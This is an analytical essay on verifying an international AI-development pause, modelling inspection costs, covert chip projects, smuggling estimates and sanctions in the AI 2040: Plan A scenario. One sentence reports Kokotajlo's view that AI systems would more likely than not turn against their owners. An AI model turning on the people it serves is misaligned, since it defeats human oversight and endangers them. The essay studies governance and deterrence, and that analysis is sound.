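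In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret, and the other can offer it concessions for not doing so. If inspections revealed only whether the first state was complying, the two could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the second state would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal, while compliance would save both sides the cost of an arms race. The argument is harder to apply to a mutual pause, because a country that has stopped its own AI programme may need a month or two to restart it. Even if it detected cheating instantly, it would be somewhat behind where it would have been without the pause.

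Coe and Vaynman leave the budget for monitoring out of their model because they consider it negligible next to the costs of arming and war. In Gan's model, the agreement ends because of that budget. At the start of the pause, each country pays 27 × 0.0319, or 0.86, for monitoring. This is more than half of what it gains from cooperating, and almost as much as the value it puts on its own survival apart from control. This seems far too high for inspections that would miss two covert projects in three.

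The figure would make more sense if it included the harm from revealed secrets, but Gan counts only resources. If the resource cost were 27 and the secrets that inspectors learned harmed each country by the same amount, the total cost would double and the agreement could not start. If the resource cost were negligible, the limit on monitoring would depend almost entirely on the harm from revealed secrets.

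AI data centres look more like interwar aircraft factories than warships, because the same chips can serve customers, permitted research and military programmes. Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement that requires states to declare large training runs. To check a declaration, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the run. From these, the inspector could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

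Daley wants inspectors to learn only whether a state is complying, much as with the missile sensor, and wants the state to be able to verify what they collected and kept. It is unproven whether this would work against a hostile government. Better analysis could increase the risk of exposing secrets, because AI tools that find violations in the data can also find secrets in it, including in records that a state handed over years earlier. States may respond by sharing less.

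In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a stronger temptation to cheat requires more intrusive monitoring, so the gain from a covert project affects both sides of the trade-off. Suppose the most intrusive inspections two countries would accept detect cheating with 60 percent probability, an invented figure. With Gan's original payoffs, the threshold for deterring cheating is 32 percent, so an agreement is possible. A 10 percent chance that control is worth 40 raises the threshold to 49 percent, and an agreement is still possible. If both countries become sure that control is worth 40, the threshold is 66 percent, and no inspections they would accept can deter cheating.

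## The covert-project estimate in AI 2040: Plan A

In Gan's model, monitoring stops being worthwhile after about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement that would last more than a decade, partly because it expects a hidden project to be very slow. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and four others, July 2026) describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

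According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They present the plan as a recommendation and don't expect governments to adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the researchers give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

### Counting the chips

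Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, outlines the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then trace existing chips by checking customer records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.

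Both countries would raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same speed. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use these AI systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Companies would publish all their AI research. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement began. AI 2040: Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

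Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. In Gan's model, by contrast, monitoring uses up more than half of what each country gains from cooperating. If the lower figures are right, the cost of hardware would not end an agreement, but those figures cover only declared data centres and leave out the cost of searching for hidden ones.

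"AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a government that hid the other 1.5 percent and used them all to develop dangerous AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The more detailed estimate in AI 2040: Plan A concerns a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. Such an effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips), before allowing for detection. One branch of the scenario describes a smaller project of about 500,000. The world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research. Timewell (2026)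 reports that the scenario's supplements were still being revised in late September, so these figures may change.

The square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock* provides a rough check on the decade estimate. Suppose a full-speed project would have had 20 million H100-equivalents, an invented figure. A hidden project with 500,000 would have 2.5 percent as much computing. Starting at automated coding, it would take about 17 years to complete takeoff if it could not add chips, but less than four if its computing doubled every six months. So the estimate is plausible only if the two governments control the supply of new chips.

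Past smuggling suggests how hard it may be to trace old chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, less than half the median.

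Smugglers may therefore have already moved more computing than the scenario's hidden project uses. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres, where inspectors could count them. But customer records are less likely to show where smuggled chips went than where other chips did, and a government that wanted to hide half a million chips could start with some of the smuggled ones.

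### Why the decade matters

A slow project also gives inspectors more time to find it. By the formula for detection over time, inspectors need an average of 0.019 findings a month, or about one every four years, to leave a hidden project only a 10 percent chance of lasting ten years undetected. At that rate, they would miss a three-year project about half the time.

Better algorithms could shorten a covert project, which could use every improvement because companies would publish their research. AI 2040: Plan A therefore proposes holding back research on better algorithms and getting progress mainly from more computing power, which does not leak to hidden sites as ideas do.

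A critic who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers who can share ideas freely will probably discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He would restrict advanced research to people with security clearance, and have Chinese officials work in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know about any such discovery, and each could run superintelligent systems without the other noticing. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but that it was open to stricter rules if there were enough political will and a way to limit the harm.

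Some of the discussion favours a different version of the plan, in which governments limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. That would leave less computing to redirect if the agreement collapsed, but it would increase the gain from cheating, because hidden chips would be a larger share of the world's AI computing. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents has 0.25 percent of a 200 million total, but 2.5 percent of a 20 million total.

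*AI 2040: Plan A* treats covert projects as much more worrying if the agreement begins deep into takeoff, and its scenario has the agreement begin about a year before AI can automate coding. But Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right and a president waits until 2029 to propose the agreement, as might happen in the scenario, the covert-project estimates probably won't apply.

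### Three ways a hidden project can end

In the branch where China attempts a covert project, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that the covert project stays undetected and advances fast enough, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

A low chance of success does not guarantee deterrence. By the simple formula, a 10 percent chance of success deters a state only if the gain is at most nine times the penalty and the inspector catches every project that fails. But a project can also fail because it is too slow, without being detected.

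Let s be the chance that the project succeeds, d the chance that the inspector catches it, and h the chance that it stays hidden but is too slow. These add up to 1. The state gets G if it succeeds and −L if the inspector catches it. Let H be its payoff from a project that is hidden but too slow. Cheating does not pay when

s·G + h·H − d·L ≤ 0,

or G ≤ (d·L − h·H)/s.

The next table shows the largest gain that this deters if the chance of success is 10 percent throughout. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and the penalty is again 9.

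| Chance that the inspector catches the project | A slow project costs the state 1 | A slow project brings it 0 | A slow project brings it 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 60% | 57 | 54 | 48 |
| 30% | 33 | 27 | 15 |
| 10% | 17 | 9 | cheating always pays |

A state with a gain of 20 would be deterred in most of these cases, but one with a gain of 91, the fast-takeoff figure from earlier sections, would cheat in all of them. In the last cell, the state would cheat even if it had no chance of success, because it so rarely gets caught and a slow project is still useful.

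AI 2040: Plan A estimates that inspectors would very likely detect a covert project of the size in its scenario, even with today's tools. It expects that by 2040 better technology, including lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data, would make it possible to be very confident that no covert project existed. If these estimates are right, the top two rows are the relevant ones. Plan A also says that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

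The condition "less than 10 percent" also allows much lower figures. If the chance of success were 1 percent, the inspector caught the project 30 percent of the time, and a slow project were worth nothing, the largest gain deterred would be 270 instead of 27.

### Does slowing the rival make cheating worthwhile?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself for China. On this view, China wins by signing the agreement and continuing a covert project, even if the project fails.

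However, China would get the same benefit by signing and complying. Since G, L and H are measured relative to complying, the slowdown does not raise the gain from cheating. It may raise the penalty, because detection could end the agreement and restart the race. If the slowdown is worth 3 to China and detection would end it, the penalty rises from 9 to 12. If the chance of detection is 60 percent and a slow project is worth nothing, the largest gain deterred then rises from 54 to 72.

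The objection is a better reason to doubt that signing proves a government intends to comply, since a government that intends to cheat from the beginning would sign just as readily.

A hidden project could still be worthwhile without succeeding if the state expects the agreement to collapse. Alexander mentions the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. If the AI agreement ended in the same way, even a slow project could give a state a head start. Each side might then destroy the other's newer data centres, but not a hidden site it did not know about. The less a government trusts the agreement to last, the more valuable a slow project becomes, and the further it moves towards the right-hand column of the table.

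Alexander thinks China would accept the agreement partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. As in the model of hardware guarantees, a state in that position may sign willingly and still be hard to deter, because a renewed race would only return it to where it was. Under Plan A, China might even resume the race in a better position than before, because the plan lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The penalty for cheating would therefore have to come mostly from losing data centres and the wealth they produce.

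### Governments that are afraid of AI

Some people discussing the plan doubt that either government would want a covert project. They argue that only governments afraid of AI would accept such strict controls, and that those governments would not secretly build what they feared. Others reply that each country always gains some power over the other by building AI slightly more capable than the agreement allows. They say that if both governments were more afraid, they would agree on a lower ceiling and then exceed it.

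A calculation with invented payoffs shows how both could be partly right. Suppose the two governments have chosen the ceiling that is best for them jointly. Slightly more capable AI would then add about as much danger as benefit, apart from the advantage it gives one side over the other. Let the advantage from exceeding the ceiling by x steps be worth 4x, and the net danger to the cheating state be x². The state does best by going two steps over, and its gain is 8 − 4 = 4. If it is twice as afraid, so that the danger is 2x², it goes only one step over and gains 2.

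With a penalty of 9, the deterrence threshold falls from 31 to 18 percent. Fear makes cheating less attractive but still tempting. Small breaches are probably harder to detect, so the lower threshold may be no easier for the inspector to reach.

Fear has more effect on a state that is considering building superintelligence in secret. Kokotajlo says that AI will be far more dangerous to its owners than nuclear weapons are to theirs. He thinks that, under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on us. By the earlier condition, c > 1 − 1/U, even a state that was sure to win and valued winning at twice the value of the agreement would not cheat if the risk of catastrophe were above 50 percent. If it valued winning at ten times the value of the agreement, the risk would have to exceed 90 percent.

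Governments also need less fear to sign an agreement than to keep it without inspections. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement makes this point about a time when both governments have very efficient algorithms. Each would have to be so convinced of the danger that it refused to run superintelligent systems even though it knew the other could be running them undetected. The commenter considers this possible but much harder to achieve.

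### Who decides that a state has cheated?

The calculations so far assume that a state is penalised whenever inspectors find evidence of cheating. In practice, people have to interpret the evidence and decide how to respond. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan has no procedures for settling disputes short of destroying data centres.

The critique discusses an episode in the scenario where a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two countries' leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. According to the critique, international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules.

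AI 2040: Plan A also compares the threat to destroy data centres with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can see them. A dangerous AI project would give no equally clear signal. The evidence might be more like the verdict of a panel of experts known for disagreeing with each other.

Ambiguous evidence weakens deterrence in the three-outcome calculation. Suppose inspectors find evidence of 80 percent of hidden projects, another 10 percent succeed, and the rest are too slow and bring the state nothing. A penalty of 9 then deters projects whose success would bring a gain of up to 0.8 × 9/0.1 = 72. Now suppose inspectors find just as much evidence, but leaders act on only half of it, so the state is penalized 40 percent of the time. Some of the ignored projects may go on to succeed, so suppose the chance of success rises to 15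 percent. The largest gain deterred then falls to 0.4 × 9/0.15 = 24.

One of the authors replied that public research and the threat of mutual destruction would significantly improve on the status quo, even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. He invited critics to propose a better international structure. In the interview, Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to US-Soviet cooperation during the Second World War, when the two countries' staffs were in constant contact although neither side fully trusted the other. Hundreds of officials in regular contact might well clear up many ambiguous findings, but the critique is right that a government would want to know beforehand what happens when they can't.

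### When the threat makes states unwilling to join

Destroying data centres is a heavy penalty, and even a state that complies must worry about suffering it. According to the critique, China might destroy both sides' computers if its economy depended less on them than America's did, or might fear that an unstable American president would do so. Governments could therefore refuse to sign.

An agreement has to satisfy two conditions: joining must be better than staying out, and complying must be better than cheating. Let V be the value of belonging to the agreement, after the cost of following its rules, compared with staying outside. Let K be the cost of hiding a violation, p the chance of a sanction for a state that cheats, and α the chance of a wrongful sanction for a state that complies. Suppose that a state keeps its gain even if the inspector catches it, but loses F through the sanction.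 The payoffs are then

- V − α·F if it joins and complies;
- V + G − K − p·F if it joins and cheats;
- 0 if it stays outside.

Complying is at least as good as cheating if F ≥ (G − K)/(p − α), provided p > α. Joining and complying is at least as good as staying outside if F ≤ V/α. The sanction must therefore be heavy enough to deter cheating but light enough that an honest state will join despite the risk of being wrongly sanctioned. With no hiding costs (K = 0) and no wrongful sanctions (α = 0), the first condition becomes p ≥ G/F. This is the simple threshold, since F equals G + L when a state keeps its gain.

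The example below uses a detection probability of 53 percent, a hiding cost of 1 and a membership value of 2, all invented. The expected gains of 10 and 46 come from the earlier example, with a 10 and 50 percent chance of fast takeoff respectively.

| Expected gain (G) | Chance of a wrongful sanction (α) | Smallest sanction that deters | Largest sanction an honest state accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
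| 10 | 5% | 19 | 40 |
| 46 | 5% | 94 | 40 |
| 46 | 1% | 87 | 200 |

In the middle row, no sanction works, because one heavy enough to deter cheating would also keep honest states out. A higher chance of fast takeoff can therefore make an agreement impossible even if the inspectors are equally good. Raising K, the cost of hiding a violation, from 1 to 10 helps, but it lowers the smallest sanction that deters only from 94 to 75. Reducing the rate of wrongful sanctions to 1 percent makes an agreement possible again.

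Plan A relies on an especially heavy sanction, the destruction of data centres, and according to the critique it will probably grow heavier as data centres support more of each economy. A state that would lose 400 from this destruction, in the units of this example, would join only if it put the chance of wrongful destruction at 0.5 percent or less. A state might value the plan's benefits at far more than 2 and so accept a higher chance, but it would still have to judge how likely its rival was to act on a mistake or a pretext.
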